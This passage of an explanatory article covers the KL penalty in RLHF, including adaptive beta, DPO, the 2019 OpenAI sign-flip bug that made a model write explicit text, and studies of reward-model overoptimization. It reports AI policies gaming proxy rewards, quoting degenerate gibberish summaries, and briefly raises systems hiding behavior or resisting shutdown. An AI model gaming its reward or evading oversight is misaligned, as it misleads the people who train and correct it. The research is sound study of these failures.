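| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 4.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | −16.0 | 4.77 |

Gibberish scores higher than fluent text only if 8 − 240β is greater than 5 − 2.3β, which means β is below about 0.0126. The best policy changes sharply around this value. At a β of 0.013, it produces about one piece of gibberish for every thousand fluent continuations, and at 0.012 it produces about 220,000 for every fluent one.

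The threshold isn't very sensitive to the assumed probability or to the number of high-scoring gibberish strings. If each gibberish token had a probability of one in a thousand, as in the last section's estimate, the threshold would be 0.018. If a million different strings were as improbable and scored as highly as this one, a policy could spread its outputs over all of them, which would reduce the KL divergence by 13.8 nats and raise the threshold to only 0.0134.

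The score matters more. If the reward model gave the gibberish 50 instead of 8, the threshold would be 0.19, and a β of 0.1 would no longer be enough. The penalty on any string is finite, so a large enough error in the reward model can always outweigh it. In Todorov's framework, a controller can make any move whose original probability is above 0. A language model gives every string some probability, so the penalty rules out no string completely.

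The KL penalty does not discourage habits the reference model already has. When Jaques and colleagues applied their method to molecules, it produced simpler ones with more carbon atoms than the original network did. They attributed this partly to the rewards, which favored simple strings, and partly to the original network, which already gave carbon a very high probability.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which each token receives a penalty of β times the difference between its log probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and the reward model's score is added only at the last token. The per-token penalties therefore give PPO information about where in a text the policy departed from the reference model. If the policy generates "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", most of the penalty falls on the words to which the reference model assigns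 low probability.

### Choosing β, or letting it adjust itself

A fixed β sets the price of drift but not the amount. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step:

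eₜ = clip( (KL(πₜ, ρ) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

The first line computes how far the divergence is from the target, as a percentage of the target, and limits the result to 20% in either direction. The second line changes β by a tenth of that percentage.

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy's divergence is 15. The error is 5/10, or 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The controller then multiplies β by 1.02, so a β of 0.100 becomes 0.102. If the divergence were 9, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1%. No step can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. A style run of 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 has nearly 2,000 batches, enough for β to change a great deal.

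The style runs used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, while the summarization runs had a fixed β and no target. With the β of 0.03 used for Reddit posts, a score increase of one standard deviation could offset the penalty for 33 nats of drift.

A target limits the average drift, so individual outputs can still drift far. In the illustrative example, always writing fluent, happy text uses only 2.3 of the 10 nats. A policy could use the rest by writing gibberish about 3% of the time, which would raise its average score by 0.1. While the divergence is below its target, a controller keeps lowering β, which strengthens the incentive to write gibberish. The effect would be less stark with real text, which offers many options between these two.

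Most later projects went back to a fixed coefficient, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Its experiments generally used 0.05, but used 0.0325 with larger reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. The larger models benefited from a weaker penalty, while smaller ones did not. This is plausibly because a policy can safely move further when the reward model makes fewer mistakes.

Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable, because they depend on the scale of the scores and sometimes on the formula. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, so a β of 0.5 there is equivalent to a β of 1 in the usual formula.

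### How much reward a nat buys

For the sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could compare their trained policies with the best possible policy, π*. They generated many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by exp(r/β), and calculated the average score that π* would get. They did this for a range of β values with a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and plotted the scores against KL divergence alongside results from PPO runs.

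The reward in the plot rises as the policy moves further from the reference model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that the samples become less natural. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO still scored well below the best possible for a given divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. So stopping early can leave a run with the penalty less optimized than the formula for π* implies.

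The estimated curve stops at moderate divergences because sampling beyond them takes too much computation, although the trained policies went further and their reward kept rising. Finding a typical output of a policy 10 nats from the reference model takes about 22,000 samples from the reference model, and at 20 nats it takes about 485 million.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that as dialogue assistants were trained, their reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. The paper suggests using this relation to estimate roughly how much a policy has to change to reach a given reward.

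The formula for π* gives a partial explanation. Suppose the scores of the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The best policy for a given β then has an average score 1/β higher and a divergence of 1/(2β²), so

gain in score = √( 2 · KL(π*, ρ) )

A KL divergence of two nats gives a reward gain of 2, and eight nats gives a gain of 4. But this compares the best policies for different values of β, whereas the pattern appeared during single training runs, before the policies had reached any optimum. Korbak and Perez list the pattern among the findings that their Bayesian account has yet to explain. The calculation also uses the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the text improves at the same rate in human judgment.

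### How the penalty became standard

Stiennon and colleagues kept the 2019 formula, but their reference model could already summarize. The penalty therefore preserved summarizing behavior, and training against the reward model only had to improve on it.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions, extended the method from single tasks to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a penalty on every token, measured from a model fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and gives its purpose as limiting overoptimization of the reward model. The penalty was not enough to preserve everything the model could do. Performance fell on some public language benchmarks, and to repair this, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning:

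objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The second average is over texts z from the pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. The KL penalty compares the models only on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so the policy can change its behavior on other kinds of text without raising the penalty. The pretraining term rewards the policy for still predicting such text well. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" in the paper means the version with both the KL penalty and the pretraining term.

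By then the reason for the penalty had become standard knowledge. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that without it, the model might produce text that is "low-quality or gibberish" but that the reward model rates highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, gives the same reason and still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF, although some recipes for training reasoning models, such as *DAPO* (2025), omit it.

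Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, goes further and removes the separate reward model, but it keeps β and the reference model. As *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it combines the penalized objective with the Bradley–Terry model of human choices. The derivation above expressed the reward through the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

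Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute for real text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. One can therefore put the policy's own log ratios into the loss for reward models and train the policy directly on the human comparisons:

loss(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_chosen|x) / ρ(y_chosen|x) ) − β log( π(y_rejected|x) / ρ(y_rejected|x) ) ) ]

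At the start of training, π equals ρ, both log ratios are 0, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen text is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected one, with a β of 0.1, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the predicted chance rises to only 53%. Reaching 73% requires a difference of 10 nats between the two log ratios, compared with 1 nat when β is 1. A small β therefore allows more drift in DPO too, even though the loss has no separate penalty term. Unlike the penalty in PPO, this loss is computed only on the texts in the comparison data, so it doesn't measure the divergence on what the policy itself would write.

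## What happened when a bug flipped the sign of the reward?

The KL penalty keeps a policy's text fluent while training raises its score. During the 2019 project, a bug made training lower the score instead, which showed how the penalty works in that case.

While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write continuations with negative sentiment. They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. By then the model wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. They found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

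OpenAI's post repeats this account almost word for word. Neither version includes a sample from the run or gives the run's length or settings, so everything known about the incident comes from a few sentences by the people involved.

### Why the text was sexually explicit

The instructions asked labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation. They also told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content "as strongly negative" and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. A reversed reward could therefore favor such content as well as sad or angry text.

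Under this rule, explicit text ends up with a lower score than sad text. A gloomy continuation sometimes wins because all four continuations shown to a labeler are gloomy, but an explicit one should lose to any inoffensive one, however gloomy. The reward model's loss function keeps lowering the score of text that always loses, so a policy trained to minimize the score learns to produce that text.

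The paper's account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", so the incident may date from the earlier version of the project, in which labelers rated texts directly instead of comparing them.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this because explicit text can be ordinary English. Suppose the reference model continues a prompt with an explicit passage one time in 1,000. A policy that writes only such passages, in the same proportions as the reference model, makes each one 1,000 times as probable, which gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This is well below the sentiment task's usual target of 10 nats.

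New labels could have made matters worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a labeler could have stopped the run, which implies that people were labeling its outputs during training. If so, each rejection of an explicit passage taught the reward model to score such passages lower, and the reversed sign turned lower scores into higher rewards. This would have pushed the policy further toward explicit text, at least until all four candidates were explicit and the labelers had to pick one anyway.

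### Working through the signs

The penalized reward has two parts, the score and the penalty for drift. Each can have the right or the wrong sign, which gives four combinations. The last column of the table shows the best policy for the three continuations of "The soup was" from earlier sections, with β = 1 and scores of 1 for "good", 0 for "cold" and 3 for "joy joy joy".

| Score | Drift | Training maximizes | Resulting text | "The soup was…" |
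|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Penalized | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and good | "good" 66%, "cold" 24%, "joy joy joy" 10% |
| Negated | Penalized | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and bad | "cold" 73%, "good" 27%, "joy joy joy" under 0.1% |
| Kept | Rewarded | r + β log(π/ρ) | Incoherent | "joy joy joy" 100% |
| Negated | Rewarded | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Incoherent | "joy joy joy" 100% |

The combination in the second row matches the incident. With it, the policy mostly writes "cold", a normal English continuation that scores lower than "good".

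In the last row, the policy settles on "joy joy joy", the output with the highest score, even though training now penalizes high scores. When drift earns a reward, the best policy always writes a single output, and its reward for drift is then −β log ρ(y|x), which is larger for less probable outputs. This reward is 4.61 for "joy joy joy" and only about 0.7 for each of the others. Subtracting the scores leaves 1.61 for "joy joy joy", 0.71 for "cold" and −0.31 for "good".

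With real text, the reward for drift would be far larger. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of OpenAI's released code, β starts at 0.15 for the style tasks. At that value, gibberish with a log probability of −240 would receive 36 points for drift alone, while the scores of ordinary continuations have a standard deviation of 1. The controller that adjusts β would make the problem worse, because it raises β when there is too much drift, and with the sign flipped, a higher β means a larger reward for drifting further.

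In the original account, Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The table shows that this would be backwards if "the reward" meant only the reward model's score. Flipping the score alone gives fluent text (second row), and flipping the penalty as well gives incoherent text (fourth row).

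The passage makes sense only if "the reward" means the whole penalized reward R, which already contains the penalty. Negating R reverses both parts:

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

This is the fourth row, and it would produce incoherent text, as they say. If the bug also flips the sign of the penalty inside R, the two minus signs on the penalty cancel:

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The result is the second row. The score has changed sign once and the penalty twice, so the penalty again works as intended.

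### What the released code can confirm

OpenAI's public code doesn't show which line was wrong. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to September 14, 2019, five days before OpenAI's post. The repository contains code for training reward models and policies, but not the system that collected labels, and OpenAI had tested it only with the smallest GPT-2. The project's description doesn't mention the bug. The order of events in the code, the exact change and the reason the change affected both signs are therefore unconfirmed.

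Such an error could easily slip through. Hugging Face's explanation of the per-token penalty prints the formula without the minus sign, so, taken literally, it would reward drift. Its example has three tokens with log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, and a score of 0.4. With a β of 0.15, the correct total is 0.36, and the formula as printed gives 0.44. Both look reasonable, so a programmer checking one example might not notice the mistake.

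### How people misremember the incident

The model trained with the bug wrote readable English, which is why "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports the incident. The gibberish commonly but mistakenly attributed to the bug came from separate runs without a KL penalty.

The KL penalty was already part of the method when the bug appeared, so the bug was not the reason for adding it. Ziegler and colleagues' explanation of the bug depends on the penalty, because the bug flipped the penalty's sign too. Without a penalty, a negated reward would probably have led to low-scoring gibberish, for the same reason that the ordinary reward led to high-scoring gibberish.

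The penalty depends only on π and ρ, so it is the same whether training raises or lowers the score. It kept the text fluent but did not correct what the model was being trained to do. Fluency made the mistake more offensive, because an explicit story can shock a reader in a way that a string of random adverbs hardly could.

The best-known retelling, the script of an animated video titled *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024), attributes the incident to one researcher's typo and a single flipped minus sign, neither of which OpenAI mentions. One wrong sign could have been enough if both parts of the reward used the same piece of code, but this is a guess.

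"Maximally bad" also needs qualification. The policy was trained to produce text that the reward model scored as low as possible, within the limits of the KL penalty, and the reward model was trained on labels made under instructions that singled out offensive content. Sexual content was bad by the standards of this labeling task, but nothing in the account suggests that it was the most harmful text the model could write.

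### A cord that any labeler could pull

Ziegler and colleagues write that a mechanism letting any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong could have prevented the incident. They suggest one like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line signal a problem and stop production.

The labelers could have noticed the problem long before the researchers woke up. According to OpenAI, labels collected during training typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had generated the samples. But the labeling system described in the paper returned only the labeler's choice, so someone shown four explicit continuations of an innocent sentence could only choose the least bad one and had no way to report the problem.

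An automatic check might have worked too. During such runs, labelers also compared samples from the current policy with samples from the reference model to measure how often the policy won. A policy that wrote only explicit text should have lost nearly all of these comparisons. A rule that stopped the run when the win rate fell far below 50% would have needed no new labels, and no one at OpenAI would have had to be awake to apply it.

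Both safeguards depend on people reading samples while the policy trains. In a pipeline with a fixed reward model and no labelers, nobody is there to stop a bad run. The developers would have to have someone read samples regularly, or compare the policy's scores with the reference model's using a separate copy of the scoring code. A check that used the same faulty code could show the reward rising steadily.

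### The debate about negated objectives

The fear that a sign error could turn a good objective into a terrible one is older than this incident. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like those of people. The AGI contains an exact description V of what humans value, and a small error could make it pursue −V instead. Yudkowsky thinks that most badly designed AGIs would kill everyone, but that one pursuing −V would aim for whatever people consider worse than death.

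In 2019 this was a thought experiment, and OpenAI's bug was a real, though much smaller, example. One reader mentioned the bug in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post about AI designs that learn a model of human values, and wrote that they now took the possibility of a negated objective more seriously.

Yudkowsky considers protecting such a system with a decoy. Its objective would be U = V + W, where W makes some pointless event, such as writing a certain number on a piece of paper, the worst possible outcome. If an error reversed U, the system would cover the universe in those pieces of paper instead of creating something worse than death. Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because the system would have a reason to delete W. Without W, nobody would have any cause to make the papers.

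The 2019 bug reversed the reward model's score but left the KL penalty working, which points to another weakness in the decoy. If an error likewise reversed only V, the objective would become −V + W, and the system would avoid the pieces of paper and pursue the opposite of what people value.

Another proposal, from online discussions of the problem, would work despite either kind of error. Let U lie between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial switch that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximizes X · U sets the switch to 1 and makes U as large as possible. If an error flips the sign of the whole product, or of U alone, the system sets the switch to −1 and still makes U as large as possible. This works only if U was learned correctly. If the labels for good and bad had been swapped while the system was learning U, the switch would make no difference.

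For early systems, Yudkowsky prefers to leave out the information that a reversed objective would need. The system would have limited tasks, and people labeling outcomes for it would give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. The instructions for the sentiment task did the opposite on a small scale by singling out explicit text as especially bad. If labelers had treated explicit text as no worse than sad text, the reversed reward might have produced mostly gloomy stories. A reader objected under the Arbital article that it is hard to learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. This is true of reward models trained on comparisons, which learn what is better and what is worse from the same choices.

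Many people who discuss the problem think a catastrophe of this kind is very unlikely, partly because a sign error is easy to detect. A system that does the reverse of what its developers want looks wrong almost immediately, while subtler errors can go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem as soon as they looked. An AI trained on a reversed objective from the start would also misbehave long before it became capable enough to hide it.

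The developers looked only after the run had ended. Computing time is expensive, so developers have good reason to train overnight. A sign could also flip after a system is in use, for example if someone changes the meaning of a setting in a database that the system still learns from. Testing before release would not catch that, and the system would already have all its abilities.

Another objection is that reversing an objective produces something very bad only if the objective was nearly right. Reversing a crude objective usually produces a system that does nothing useful, and a reversed sign elsewhere in the program may just stop the system from learning. The table above partly supports this, since two of the three wrong combinations produce incoherent text. The 2019 bug led to readable, offensive text only because the reward model had learned what labelers rejected and the KL penalty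 still worked.

But these conditions are not especially rare. RLHF is supposed to produce a reward model that reflects human judgment and a policy that stays fluent, so the better a project does at both, the worse the result of reversing only the reward model's score. The same pattern appeared in drug discovery research published in 2022, in which a company deliberately reversed the part of its software's objective that penalized toxicity and kept the part that rewarded biological activity. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many other molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. Because the change was deliberate, the case isn't evidence of how often such errors happen, but it shows how harmful a partly reversed objective can be when the rest of the system works.

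The 2019 incident is good evidence that a sign error can get into a training run at a leading laboratory and still produce a working system with a bad goal, rather than harmless nonsense. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sign errors occurred in similar projects, and researchers would have had little reason to report the ones that produced incoherent text. On AGI, the incident supports the skeptics on one important point, since the fault was obvious to the first researcher who read the output. It doesn't show whether a much more capable system would be as easy to catch, because this model only continued book excerpts and had no way to hide its behavior or resist being switched off.

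## What happens when the penalty is present but weak?

The sentiment policies that wrote gibberish had no KL penalty, and the sign-flip bug left the penalty at full strength. Stiennon and colleagues studied the range in between. They trained several policies against the same reward model with different values of β, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones.

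Loosening the penalty helped at first. Policies that moved slightly away from the reference model wrote better summaries than it did. Policies that moved further kept earning higher scores from the reward model, but labelers liked their summaries less than those scores predicted. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

This is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy gets high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer measure quality.

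Three of the policies trained against this reward model show how quickly drift grows as β shrinks:

| β | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied the divergence by five. In the bell-curve calculation in the section on the penalty's origins, divergence is proportional to 1/β², so halving β would multiply it by four. The most extreme policy that Stiennon and colleagues describe was 250 nats from the reference model. If the trend in the table continued that far, its β would have been roughly 0.015.

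That coefficient is not far below one that worked well. The study's main models used a β of 0.05 with later reward models and ended at KL divergences of 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

Even at 14 nats, the larger reward model agreed with labelers less often on pairs of summaries from the trained policy (62%) than on pairs from the reference model (70%). Labelers also agreed less with one another on the policy's summaries (60%, compared with 71% on the reference model's), so the comparisons had probably become harder. At this distance, the reward model was still about as reliable as a second labeler.

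### Summaries from a policy at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from the extreme policy. Four of them begin like this:

| Subject of the post | Start of the summary |
|---|---|
| A landlord hasn't repaired a broken fridge | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" |
| A 28-year-old man wants to learn gymnastics | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" |
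| A girlfriend keeps talking to an ex who still loves her | "girlfriend stubbornly continue talkin with estranged ex" |
| Someone laid off a year ago lacks the motivation to find a job | "kid stubbornly postponees pursuing job citing medical reasons" |

All eight then follow the same template: three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting", some form of "thoghtwise", a complaint about something "dumbass", and a plea that includes "pls", often as "pls halp".

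The summaries are terrible, but they convey enough of the gist that a reader could easily match each one to its post. The details are unreliable. For example, the human-written summary of the last post doesn't mention any medical reasons.

The unpenalized sentiment policy, by contrast, wrote the same string after every prompt. The weak penalty is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the summarization policy had also moved far enough from the reference model to lose most of its English. For a summary of 48 tokens, the limit for this task, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

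The reward explains more, because the reward model, unlike the sentiment classifier, was trained on labelers' judgments of how well a text represented a particular post, and so learned to reward staying on topic. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with reward models slightly newer than the one behind the samples. The 1.3-billion-parameter version scored a post's real title higher than a random one 97% of the time. It was much less sensitive to coherence. Given the first three sentences of a post, it scored the original order higher than a shuffled one only 68% of the time. The extreme policy's summaries fit this pattern, since they stay on topic but no longer read like normal prose.

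The pleas for help also have a likely source in the training data. More than 60% of the posts came from two relationship forums, where people often ask for advice. When "What should I do?" was added to the end of a human-written summary, the same reward model scored the new version higher than the original about 66% of the time, even for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question is out of place. "Pls halp" looks like an exaggerated version of that question, though the misspellings have no obvious explanation.

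### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human labelers would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues first used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They used these labels to train and test much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy to increase its score from a small model, the proxy reward, and used the gold model to track how good the answers really were. In nearly all of these runs β was 0, and only PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift.

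They also tried best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n answers and the proxy model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means more optimization. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which is correct. With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

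The tornado answer is fluent English, so overoptimization doesn't have to produce gibberish. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. With 30,000 candidates, for example, the answer with the highest proxy score described a pothole, and its gold score was even higher than that of the sponge answer.

### The curve and its peak

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

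R(d) = d · (α − β′ log d), where d = √KL(π, ρ)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting policy at 0. The parameters α and β′ come from fitting the curve to the data, and β′ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. The expression in parentheses is the average gain per unit of d, which shrinks as the policy moves away from the starting policy.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

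dR/dd = α − β′ log d − β′ = 0

log d\* = α/β′ − 1

The second derivative is −β′/d, which is negative, so this is a maximum. The divergence at the peak is therefore

KL\* = d\*² = exp( 2(α/β′ − 1) )

Substituting log d\* into the formula gives a peak reward of β′ · d\*. The gain falls to zero when log d = α/β′. At that point, d is e times d\*, and the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

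With the invented values α = 1 and β′ = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 (peak) | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 250 | −1.65 |

The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so a policy can miss the best divergence by a factor of two without losing much. In this example, even a policy with a divergence of 50 nats loses only 14% of the gain.

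Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, not because theory led them to it. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They tested the formula for best-of-n, d · (α − β′d), more strictly. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

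The true reward can fall after its peak only if the proxy score's errors get worse as the policy goes off-distribution. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise. If quality and noise varied equally, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which longer ones are always better. It will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

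The gold model is also a reward model, and nobody checked its scores against human judgment for policies far from the reference model. Its mistakes may also resemble those of the proxy models. Stiennon and colleagues tested fewer policies but had people judge them, so their study complements the gold-model results.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

When Gao and colleagues increased the size of the reward model, α stayed about the same for reinforcement learning while β′ fell smoothly. The peak is very sensitive to β′. In the example above, lowering β′ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the best gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09.

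Making the policy larger changed much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curve changed with the amount of data.

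In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxy models had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy model, this peak closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Using log M without the square root fit nearly as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fit much worse (0.571).

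Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, and it implies that the useful KL budget grows no faster than log M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 extra nats. They did not train any policies, however, and 8,192 candidates with best-of-n correspond to only 8 nats. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so their budgets don't apply directly to PPO.

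Collecting new comparisons from the changing policy should also help. According to Gao and colleagues, if the fitted curve restarts each time the reward model is retrained, splitting a run into k equal stages adds β′ · d · log k to the final gold reward, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this with simulations that use a gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared.

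Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak support for this. Newer evidence suggests that held-out tests can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges supplied preferences to train a policy with an online form of DPO, the immediate judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

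In runs with a β of 0.02 and judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on the gold judge's Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. The result shows that the rise and fall seen in 2020 still occurs with recent models. The policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961, but the two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

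### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty and varied β. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same regardless of β. A policy that the penalty held at 20 nats was no better than an unpenalized policy when it reached 20 nats, so they compared the penalty's effect to early stopping.

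The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected from the formula for the best policy π\*, because no other policy with the same divergence has a higher average score. But the gold reward at a given divergence did not increase.

If this held generally, the unpenalized sentiment policy would have written gibberish because it trained for too long, and stopping it at around 10 nats might have given passable cheerful English. The penalty would still be convenient, because the run would level off without anyone having to stop it at the right moment. Either way, the developers would have to find the right divergence, by choosing β or when to stop.

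Gao and colleagues warned that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also noted that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they didn't know why. Lambert takes the opposite view, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, but cites no experiment to support it.

The best recent test is Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions, with and without a KL penalty, and applied early stopping to every run. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the model's answer to a reference answer:

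| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, the last two columns should be about equal. The penalty did better at all three sizes, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The comparison favors the penalty somewhat, because the researchers tuned β at each size, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting. They also didn't compare the policies at equal divergence, so the two curves could still coincide if the unpenalized runs stopped at the wrong point.

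A second experiment in the same paper tests the curve itself. On the Reddit summarization task, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is the same as weakening the penalty. The best policy after one stage is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β), and using it as the new reference model gives

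π₂ ∝ ρ · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = ρ · exp( r/(β/2) )

In theory, two stages with β, with the reference policy reset to the current policy between them, should end at the same policy as one stage with β/2. In practice, no fixed β matched the gold scores achieved with resets. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against human-written summaries was 62.2% with a well-tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Three of the four models improved, while the largest Qwen model stayed about the same (82.5% and 82.0%).

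The runs with resets took many more training steps, which may account for some of the gain. Still, they show that a policy's quality depends on both how it was trained and its distance from the original model. The 2022 finding is therefore best read as a result about one PPO setup. The results may differ because Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so PPO's limit on updates had no effect. That limit may have protected the unpenalized runs in 2022.

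There is other recent evidence that a weak penalty can do harm. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried several values of β and found that the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A different constraint, which kept the policy to the kinds of answers covered by the reward model's training data, avoided overoptimization at larger divergences. The reward model can therefore fail after a small change in the policy and remain reliable after a much larger one, depending on which kinds of answers the policy moves toward.

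## What do the degenerate outputs show about reward models?

A reward model can predict labelers' choices well on ordinary text and still give gibberish a very high score. There are two common explanations, and the problem would be easier to fix under one than under the other.

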